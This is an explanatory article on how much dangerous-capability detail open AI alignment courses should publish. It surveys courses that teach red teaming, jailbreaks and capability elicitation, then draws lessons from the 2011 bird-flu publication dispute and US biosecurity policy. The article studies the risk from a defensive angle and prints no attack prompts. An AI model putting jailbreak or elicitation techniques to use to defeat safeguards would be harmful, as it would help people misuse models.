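# How much dangerous-capability detail should open alignment education contain?

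## What does alignment education teach, and which parts could be misused?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider study of how to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Open alignment education is teaching in these subjects that is available to almost anyone, through free online courses, exercises with worked solutions on public websites, and university classes that put their lectures and reading lists online. Much of the content is ordinary machine learning, but some of it trains people to find the worst that a model can do, and someone who wanted to cause harm could use part of that knowledge. Teachers therefore have to decide how much detail to put in a lesson without knowing who will read it. Biologists have fought over a similar problem, most famously over two bird flu experiments in 2011.

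### What current courses teach

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is easy to join. It is free and takes 30 hours online, over six days or six weeks. Participants meet in groups of about eight, and an expert leads the discussion. The course is meant for people with a technical background, but those who do not quite fit the profile may also apply. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

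The third of six units, "Detecting danger", covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. BlueDot Impact's *Evaluations* lists readings that include an essay calling for a science of evaluations, a system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model), two benchmarks of hacking ability, and an article on whether AI companies' biological tests measure the risk of bioweapons at all. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* outlines an hour and forty minutes on evaluations, followed by an optional hour on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests for safety. The work is mostly reading, writing and discussion.

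The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, is more hands-on. In its report on the eighth round, held in May and June 2026, ARENA (2026) describes a week in which participants build dangerous-capability evaluations. Some are multiple-choice tests and others are tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The week also covers threat modelling (working out who might do what harm, and how) and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software library for running evaluations.

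ARENA (2026) lists "building and eliciting LM agents" among the topics in its call for the ninth round. Capability elicitation means getting an AI system to show the most it can do, so that testers do not underrate it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, points out that evaluators typically make statements about a model's maximum capacity. If they draw out only half of what the model can do, they may give a false all-clear. ARENA teaches the skill through Wikipedia racing, a game in which players follow links from one article to another. Learners build an agent that plays the game, then use published elicitation techniques to improve its play. The game is a stand-in task, meaning a harmless exercise that trains the same skill as a hazardous one.

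University classes often spend more time on attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, so that its makers can fix the faults. People in AI use the term loosely, for anything from an afternoon of awkward questions to a long technical attack. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, gave one session to jailbreaks and related attacks, with two guest lecturers from Anthropic. In the planned class experiment, a student red team would collect jailbreaks while a blue team of defenders studied how a model responded at different levels of reasoning effort. The instructor, Boaz Barak, also works at OpenAI. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he justified the emphasis on evaluation by experience elsewhere in AI, where researchers can usually improve on an objective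 once they can measure it.

Stanford (2025) scheduled autumn sessions on red teaming and jailbreaks. Swarthmore's seminar on AI security this fall covers both topics, as well as the disclosure of flaws, and Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) listed "dual-use risks" as a separate topic on its syllabus. Outside degree programmes, XLab, a University of Chicago group, offers a free online guide whose coding exercises reproduce published attacks and defences. The guide begins with a note on ethics.

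These examples may overstate how common such teaching is. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) surveyed AI safety curricula around the world and found that relatively few courses in Japan combine instruction in AI capabilities with systematic safety evaluation. To fill the gap, they built a seven-week course with a final project on evaluating risks and planning how to reduce them. There seems to be demand for such teaching. When ARENA asked its latest participants what they would like added, red teaming was among the most frequent answers, and jailbreaks also came up.

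### Dual-use skills and information hazards

Knowledge is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. Elicitation is a clear example, because an evaluator wants a model's best performance to report it, and someone planning an attack wants the same performance to use it. ARENA acknowledges a milder version of the problem. The skills it teaches apply to general AI development as well as to safety work, so it selects participants partly on how likely they are to go into safety. ARENA's concern is participants' careers rather than crime, but both problems arise because a technique works equally well for people with different aims.

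Most knowledge is dual-use to some degree, so calling material "dual-use" does not settle much. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, therefore concentrates on information that someone could misapply to cause a serious and widespread threat "with no, or only minor, modification". The phrase comes from the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers life-science research of that kind. The test is how much someone would have to change or add before the information could cause harm. A finished tool for defeating safeguards would need much less further work than a lecture on the fact that safeguards sometimes fail.

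The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the more general term. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He was drawing up a catalogue and deliberately did not weigh the harms against the benefits of knowledge, so the paper cannot tell a teacher whether to publish. But three of his categories are useful for looking at a syllabus:

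- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person requires.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at an especially potent possibility, even one already in the open literature.

The third is awkward for educators. Bostrom argued that someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and that anything that narrows the search helps them. Course designers do this kind of narrowing when they select what matters from a large literature and put it in a sensible order, which is a good part of why a course is worth taking. But Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

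How much any of this matters depends on uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gets from a source, compared with what they could do without it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains that evaluators measure uplift from AI models by having testers attempt a task with and without the model and comparing the results. A model might lower the barrier to misuse by making a task quicker or easier, or raise the ceiling by making a more dangerous outcome possible. The same comparison applies to a lesson, though it is easy to forget when the material looks frightening. A dull page that saves a month of trial and error might give quite a lot of uplift, while an alarming page gives none to a reader who would have found the same thing elsewhere in ten minutes.

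### Two kinds of danger

An evaluation course can contain two kinds of risky knowledge. One is how to test a model or get around its safeguards, and the other is the hazardous subject matter that a test may contain. One of CSET's examples of a capability test asks a chatbot about virulence factors, the traits that help a pathogen cause disease, or about protocols for particular virology experiments. Someone has to write those questions and, if the test is scored, the correct answers. Together, the questions and answer key amount to a short text on dangerous biology, whatever their purpose.

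Knowledge about models leads to harm less directly than facts about a pathogen, which can be used without a model and which no developer can patch. A person who knows about models still needs one that has the dangerous ability and a method that still works on it. Developers repair safeguards and replace old models, so a particular jailbreak may stop working, though this is less likely for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation. The person must then act on the model's answers. CSET distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to a malicious actor, and a capable model is not necessarily a useful one. Skill with models is more worrying in one respect, because a person who has become good at elicitation can apply that skill to the next model and to a different subject.

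Method and subject matter are fairly easy to separate in biology but not in cybersecurity, where a test of hacking ability often contains both a flawed program and a working way to exploit it. This is not a marginal case, since BlueDot Impact's reading list includes two hacking benchmarks.

A course can teach some alignment skills without including hazardous content. For example, students can practice elicitation with the Wikipedia game, and they can debate whether a biological benchmark measures the right thing without the course reproducing any of its questions.

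### Five levels of detail

People who disagree about whether a course should "cover jailbreaks" may have very different lessons in mind. The scale below distinguishes these lessons. It is specific to this reference and is not a standard in the field.

| Level | What the material contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weakness exists | Testers got a chatbot to answer questions that it should have refused. |
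| 2 | The class of mechanism | The fault lay in the model's safety training and not in the filter that checks its answers. |
| 3 | The general testing procedure | Testers decide in advance what counts as a failure, make repeated attempts and compare the failure rate with an older model's. |
| 4 | Ready-to-use prompts, code or settings | A learner can run the file against a live model without changing anything. |
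| 5 | The hazardous subject matter itself | A set of questions about a dangerous pathogen comes with the correct answers. |

In Bostrom's terms, levels 1 and 2 carry at most an idea hazard, data hazards occur mainly at levels 4 and 5, and an attention hazard can occur at any level. The biggest increase in risk is probably from level 3 to level 4. Up to level 3, readers still have to do the work themselves, and that work requires much of the skill. At level 4 the author has done it for them, which is roughly what the phrase "no, or only minor, modification" is meant to cover.

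Level 5 material need not include level 4 material. A multiple-choice test about pathogens, for example, may involve no jailbreak and still contain the most hazardous material in the course. The hazard at level 4 also depends on what the code is for. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, reports that the exercises come with full public solutions, so they are in a ready-to-use form, but the elicitation exercise produces a better player of a Wikipedia game. However, general techniques for improving an agent carry over to other tasks. A lesson that stops at level 2 can also link to a paper that reaches level 4, so the lesson's level depends partly on whether one counts the link.

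### Why it matters that the teaching is open

Several of these programmes choose their students carefully. ARENA had 571 applications for its eighth round, and 26 people finished it. ARENA screens applicants with a form, a coding test and an interview, and looks for people who care about making AI go well. But anyone can use its exercises online. Kaieda, a software developer working through them alone, notes that a learner can start in a browser without installing anything.

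Harvard's course had a similar split. Barak capped the number of students and set a qualifying assignment to keep discussion workable and because computing resources were limited, not for security. Harvard planned to record and publish the lectures. Oxford reserved its laboratory sessions for one doctoral programme and promised to make the lab materials available. BlueDot Impact requires a free account for the full course content, but an account can tell BlueDot little about who is reading. In all these cases, selection affects who gets a seat and a teacher's time much more than who gets the course materials.

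A closed class has staff who can answer questions about what is allowed and enforce the rules, while an open web page can only print the same rules. Swarthmore forbids its students to run any technique from the seminar against a system, model or dataset unless they own it or have explicit written permission to test it. The labs use the college's own infrastructure or models and data that the course provides, and students who are unsure about an experiment must ask first. The instructor knows the students' names, and anyone who ignores the rule can face legal and academic consequences.

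The other difference is that nobody can recall a published page. A teacher who regrets a handout can drop it from next year's class, and only a few dozen people will have seen it. On 12 August 2026 Kaieda counted 777 forks (copies in other people's accounts) of ARENA's materials on the code-sharing site GitHub. That reach is good for a Wikipedia game. With material at level 4 or 5, however, an author can add detail later but cannot take back what is already published. Being unable to withdraw material matters less for a prompt that a developer will soon make useless than for facts about a pathogen, which stay true.

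One copy of ARENA's introductory notes, in an account the authors don't control, still describes an older edition of the course and uses the UK AI Security Institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute. The copy has no stars and one watcher, so hardly anyone can be following it. It won't include corrections to the original unless its owner adds them.

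## What happened when biologists had to decide whether to publish?

In 2011, two teams wrote up experiments on bird flu, and two scientific journals, a US advisory board, the World Health Organization (WHO) and eventually the Dutch courts faced a version of the teacher's problem. Most of them published their reasons, so the dispute is unusually easy to follow. The US board voted unanimously to hold back the details, then recommended publishing them about four months later.

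### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections. It did not pass easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could acquire that ability. To find out, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to model human infection.

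This was gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Van der Bruggen (2015) points out in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that such work is routine in modern biology and not concerning in itself. The dispute is over the subset of this research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. Two months later he told the journal *Science* that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, Cohen (2012) compares that remark with Fouchier's later, milder statements. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on dual-use biology, to review both.

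The board could only advise. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, reports its recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board also wanted the authors to explain the work's public health purpose and their safety measures. On the five-level scale, it recommended publishing at level 1 and withholding level 5.

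Board members explained their reasons in *Science* at the end of January. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article and most of the official statements. The members thought the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They believed the public would get most of the benefit from the result alone, which was a warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and that governments should prepare. They knew their request was unprecedented in the life sciences, where other scientists normally need the methods to check a result. They compared their position with that of physicists working on nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

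By then the flu researchers had voluntarily stopped the experiments. On 20 January the two teams and others in the field announced a 60-day pause, which in the end lasted a year.

### The WHO meeting and the second vote

On 16 and 17 February, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva. They read both papers in full and in redacted form under tight security, and reached a different conclusion from the board. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the participants thought that public health laboratories could use the details to watch for dangerous changes in viruses circulating among birds and people, and that the results might also help with vaccines. They doubted that redaction would keep much secret, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They also saw no practical way to give the details only to people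 who needed them. But nobody wanted to publish at once. The group first asked for a plan to explain the work to the public and a safety review.

The group's make-up probably mattered. Most of its members were flu researchers, according to Cohen, and Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part. WHO had also told participants to look for practical solutions and not to debate the wider social concerns at the meeting. A group with those instructions was likely to notice that redaction was impractical, but it was less well placed to judge the likelihood of misuse, which was the board's main worry.

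The public account of the virus then changed. At a meeting in Washington on 29 February, Fouchier said that his virus spread less well than seasonal flu and that ferrets which caught it through the air did not die. In Malta he had reportedly said that it spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and he did not answer when *Science* asked about the discrepancy. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded both teams, told Cohen that the change came much less from new data than from a clearer understanding of the old data. *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all seven said that, at first sight, the clarifications had not changed their minds.

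The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, heard unpublished findings about how the virus was evolving in the field, and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

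NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning of both the majority and the minority. The majority held that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It still held that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let someone make a virus with both properties. The majority also gave more weight than before to surveillance, citing the new field evidence, and to international cooperation. Countries with outbreaks were supposed to share virus samples internationally, and they might reasonably resent it if the United States withheld what researchers had learned from those samples.

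The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought Fouchier's virus did appear to have kept its virulence, so his data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might not evolve along the path found in the laboratory, and health workers watching for the published changes might overlook more important ones. Existing surveillance could not spot a fast-spreading strain in time anyway.

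So the vote depended partly on a factual question about one virus and partly on how soon anybody could use the results. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later said that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". Outsiders can't tell how much each new piece of information affected the vote, because the security briefing was classified and the field evidence was unpublished.

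Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought nobody should have funded the experiments, gave Butler and Ledford a simpler explanation in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He said the decision was practical, because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. His explanation and the board's could both be right. The NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

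### Osterholm's complaint

One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote in a six-page letter to NIH that the officials who planned the March meeting had arranged it in a way that produced the result. The letter leaked within two weeks. CIDRAP News, a publication of the centre Osterholm directs, summarised it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He said that the meeting gave a one-sided picture and that officials cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

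His most specific objection was that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, so the decision would affect them. He also wrote that the board heard from nobody directly involved in controlling bird flu, although the case for publication relied heavily on surveillance. He called the security briefing "useless", partly because it left out the risk that careless scientists, rather than terrorists, would repeat the experiments in poorly protected laboratories. He also pointed out that Fouchier had told the meeting of further unpublished results, which would raise the same questions again.

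Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected all of this in a long reply. According to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012), she said that NIH had sent members the draft agenda in advance and could find no comments from him. She also said that officials responsible for surveillance had attended and that many members had called the briefing thorough. She added that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality and had discussed at length whether the papers would help an attacker.

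Her answers address the agenda and the guest list fairly well, but the conflict of interest less well. The board's members came from many fields, and one was a retired judge, so they depended on specialists to tell them how hard the work would be to repeat. Nearly all specialists in a narrow technique use it themselves. The same difficulty arises when the people who know most about breaking AI safeguards judge whether a lesson on the subject is safe.

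### Why partial publication failed

Under the December plan, the journals would publish the conclusions, and a secure system would pass the details to people with a legitimate need for them. Giving sensitive material only to vetted people under agreed terms is called managed access. According to the NSABB draft report, the editors would consider leaving data out only if the full details could reach the researchers and health agencies that needed them. The US government began work on a system, but when the board asked about progress in March, officials said they had not yet found one.

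The questions listed by the WHO group show why restricting access was hard. Someone had to set the criteria for access, choose an organisation to apply them, send the material securely to laboratories in many countries and make sure the recipients kept it secret. One team worked in the Netherlands, and the journals had readers worldwide. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, an authority "able and willing to decide on distribution did not exist".

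US export controls exempt published research but can apply to research withheld from publication. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* explains that scientists would then need a licence even to discuss the research with foreigners, and that in the H5N1 case the controls would have kept information from reaching international public health partners. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from many of the people the secure system was meant to serve.

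Board members on both sides of the 12–6 vote still called for a controlled-access system, since they expected other cases where it would be essential. The 2012 attempt failed mostly because of time and administration. A government cannot easily set up an international vetting system while two finished papers wait at the journals. AI evaluators have since built working schemes for smaller groups of recipients. The other WHO objection, that experts could fill in the gaps, would have applied even with a perfect system, but redaction is mainly meant to stop readers who can't fill them in.

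Partial publication did go ahead in a smaller case. In 2013 a team reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment existed. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk, because few groups could then work on a treatment or check the claim. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that existing antitoxins did work.

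### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get its permission. In March 2012 the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send the details outside the European Union. The government relied on EU rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which cover certain dangerous pathogens and technical data about them. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a permit. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest and received the permit on 27 April.

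Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to challenge the principle. It argued that Fouchier's work was exempt from the rules both as basic research and as information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch court disagreed. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court ruled that making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, that courts should read the exemptions narrowly, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their own work is basic. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds, finding that Erasmus had nothing to sue about because it had received its licence.

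The appeal left open whether researchers needed an export licence to publish. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, wrote in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people involved assumed they still did, although the judgment in favour of the requirement no longer had any force. An article in a Dutch journal with Dutch readers might not strictly need a licence, but it would spread around the world within days. No one knew what the rule meant for a conference talk or an email either. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public, but he had already announced his first results in Malta.

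Fouchier had apparently broken no rule before he tried to publish. He had complied with the conditions on his laboratory and his funding, and had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. According to Van der Bruggen, the existing rules dealt with what happens inside a laboratory, and people had given little thought to the information that comes out of it. The funding began four or five years before the Malta talk, so anyone who had asked at the start what the team would publish if it succeeded would have had years to set up an access scheme. The US government adopted a policy of earlier review in the same week as the board's second vote.

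### Mousepox, the 1918 flu and horsepox

Three other decisions ended in publication. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that someone might use the same approach to defeat the smallpox vaccine. In the argument that followed, as Lewis and colleagues describe it, the Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another group, unaware of the risk, might otherwise make a dangerous virus by accident, while critics thought the information could only do harm. Two scientists at the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have done the work. Other experts credited the paper with prompting a search for smallpox drugs, since it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

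The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus caused much less trouble. In September 2005 the NSABB reviewed two papers on the virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and concluded that the journals should publish them openly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, say that the board decided quickly and without much public debate. Oddly, a virus with that record met less resistance than one that had never spread among people. One possible reason is the far higher death rate in confirmed H5N1 cases. Another may be that government scientists did the 1918 work and nobody announced it in the kind of language Fouchier used.

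David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't make people ill. The argument over the experiment began long before the paper appeared. Evans described the work at a WHO meeting in November 2016, and the drug company Tonix issued a press release the following March. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

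Critics objected because the same approach could in principle recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, Inglesby (2018) argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. The researchers replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) that advances in synthetic biology had already weakened the strategy of keeping smallpox in two secure stores. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) blamed the press coverage as well as the paper, because journalists had explained the method's implications to readers who would never have opened the journal.

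### The unilateralist's curse

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether the synthesis of horsepox was an example of a more general problem. If 99 scientists out of 100 leave a dangerous project alone and one goes ahead, the restraint of the 99 may achieve nothing. Lewis took the idea from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which shows that this can happen even when everyone means well.

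In their model, N people can each take some action, such as publishing a result, and one of them is enough to make it happen. The action's true value to society is V, which nobody knows. Each person estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose that V is in fact negative, so that nobody should act. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability that one particular person acts by mistake is 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of the N people does so is

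1 − F(−V)ᴺ

which rises towards 1 as N grows. Let V be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people the chance that somebody does is about half, and with ten it is over 80 per cent. None of them is biased or reckless. The trouble is that the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and in a large group the most optimistic estimate is usually too high.

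The horsepox paper fits this pattern in one respect. Two journals rejected it and a third accepted it, and an author needs only one acceptance. It was an instance of the curse only if publication did more harm than good. Inglesby and Evans disagree about that, and their disagreement can't be resolved with the model. In the model, everyone is trying to serve the common good, but scientists and companies also have careers and products to think of, which would make publication even more likely.

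*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the result depends on people taking their own estimates at face value. A rational person would reason that their decision only matters if everyone else has held back, and would treat that as evidence against going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues say much the same and work out how cautious such a person should be. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if their estimate of the value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. They add that the curse reverses when any one member of a group can block something, because then the most pessimistic person decides. An editor or licensing office with a veto could therefore stop useful work.

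Course authors are in much the same position. When a dozen groups teach red teaming independently, the least cautious group determines what is available to the public. A cautious author controls only what their own course adds. But an author about to include something that every comparable course leaves out should ask whether the others had a reason.

### How far a course resembles a paper

The case most resembles open alignment education at the moment of release. Until the spring of 2012, only a small circle had read the two manuscripts, and a board could still debate who else should. Once *Nature* and *Science* published them, the decision could not be reversed, just as a course page cannot be recalled after people have copied it. Surveillance laboratories and would-be attackers could read the same text.

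The biggest difference between the board's decision and one about a course is novelty. In December 2011 the board was considering facts that hardly anyone knew. Most of what a course teaches is already in papers, manuals and other courses, so leaving something out keeps less from an attacker than redaction would have then.

But a course explains more than a paper does, which adds to its risk. Methods sections are terse. *A Holistic Assessment* describes them as the outline of a path rather than a step-by-step recipe, and adds that this favours readers who already have experience. A good course deliberately makes the material usable by beginners, supplying the missing steps, warning of common mistakes and providing code that runs. It may therefore be more dangerous than a paper in a beginner's hands, even if everything in it is five years old, though an expert may be able to do more harm with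 the paper.

The other large difference is that a teacher can change the example. Fouchier could not have swapped H5N1 for a harmless virus, because his finding was about H5N1. The case for full publication was strong for the same reason, since surveillance laboratories wanted to look for the specific mutations and a general lesson would not have helped them. Students seldom need that kind of detail, as ARENA's Wikipedia game shows. An exception might be a person training to write biological tests, who at some point has to see real ones.

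This freedom also removes the obstacle that made redaction fail. The journals could not drop the details without arranging for somebody else to supply them, whereas a course that uses a harmless task withholds nothing its students need. Readers also see no gap where the interesting part was. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy imposed late can backfire, and the bird flu papers became famous largely because a board tried to restrict them. Picking a safer example while drafting a lesson takes an afternoon and attracts no such attention.

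The stakes are also usually lower in alignment education. The board was worried about a pandemic, and most alignment lessons contain nothing comparable unless they reach level 5. But a course author can put a lesson online the evening they write it without asking anybody, whereas the bird flu papers went through a funder, two journals, an advisory board, an international meeting and a government before publication.

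## How do biosecurity rules and biosecurity courses treat dangerous information?

Nobody has to approve an alignment course before it goes online. Biology teachers generally don't face stricter rules, even though their field has had official policies on dangerous research for years. US policy governs experiments, mainly those the government funds, and hardly mentions what a lecturer may say about them. Two areas of law do apply to teaching, but both give teachers a lot of freedom. Biosecurity teachers have therefore made their own rules, which are much more cautious than the law.

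### US policy from 2004 to 2024

In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review in advance. It preferred to let scientists and journals police publication themselves. It also wanted professional societies to teach scientists about dual-use problems, and it proposed the advisory board that became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

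Binding policy took another eight years. The 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), released the week of the board's second vote on the bird flu papers, required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. It applied only to experiments that used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to identify the same kind of work in their own laboratories. In 2017 the White House added guidance on how departments should review proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

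In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged all three into one policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September 2025, and the replacement is dated 20 July 2026.

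### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

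1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are nearly the same seven effects as in the 2012 policy. But the new policy has no list of agents, and it forbids work that the earlier policies sent to reviewers. The two ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban, because both teams set out to learn whether they could make a virus spread between mammals. The policy also stops funding for life-science research in countries "of concern" or with institutions and people abroad that the government classifies the same way.

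A second group, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still get funding after a review. Before applying, researchers must state in writing whether their project belongs in either group. If it may, they write a risk-benefit analysis with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. A single national body then reviews the proposal and advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. It must make sure that the work will not turn into the forbidden kind. The body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that the policy does not apply to them.

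Some of these provisions would have answered Michael Osterholm's complaints about the NSABB. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and include specialists in public health and agricultural preparedness. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, omitting sensitive information. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although federal agencies set it up and its members include both officials and outside experts.

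The policy is inconsistent about when these rules start. Its first section gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their guidance, but its fourth section gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. These could be two separate documents, but NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions only the 120 days. At the start of September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's requirements as forthcoming. As of early December, it was unclear whether any agency had met the November deadline. Projects that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the guidance is out and the review body exists.

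Scientists' main complaint is that they cannot tell what the policy covers. Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could end up applying the policy far too loosely or far too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories could shut down work the country needs for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Experts had also called the executive order vague and overly broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in May 2025, and fourteen months of drafting did not resolve that complaint.

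The critics seem to be right about the definitions, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". Researchers have to judge whether the risk of a bad outcome is "substantial", which means the work is forbidden, or merely possible, which means it goes to review. A footnote adds that the benefits of work on medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm, without explaining how that fits with an outright ban. Someone who fails to recognise and report that a project has become dangerous can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

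Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The policy describes itself as a move from a "list-based" approach to a "risk-based" one. Anyone can check whether a virus is on a list of 15, but the list misses dangerous viruses that aren't on it. A general definition covers new cases, though people then argue about its limits. Anyone writing a rule about dangerous course content has to make the same choice between naming forbidden topics and describing a kind of harm.

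### What the policy says about information

The policy addresses information mostly at the planning stage. Under its definition, "significant negative societal consequences" could include an information hazard, and researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a proposal. Reviewers can therefore object to an experiment because of what people could learn from its result, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory.

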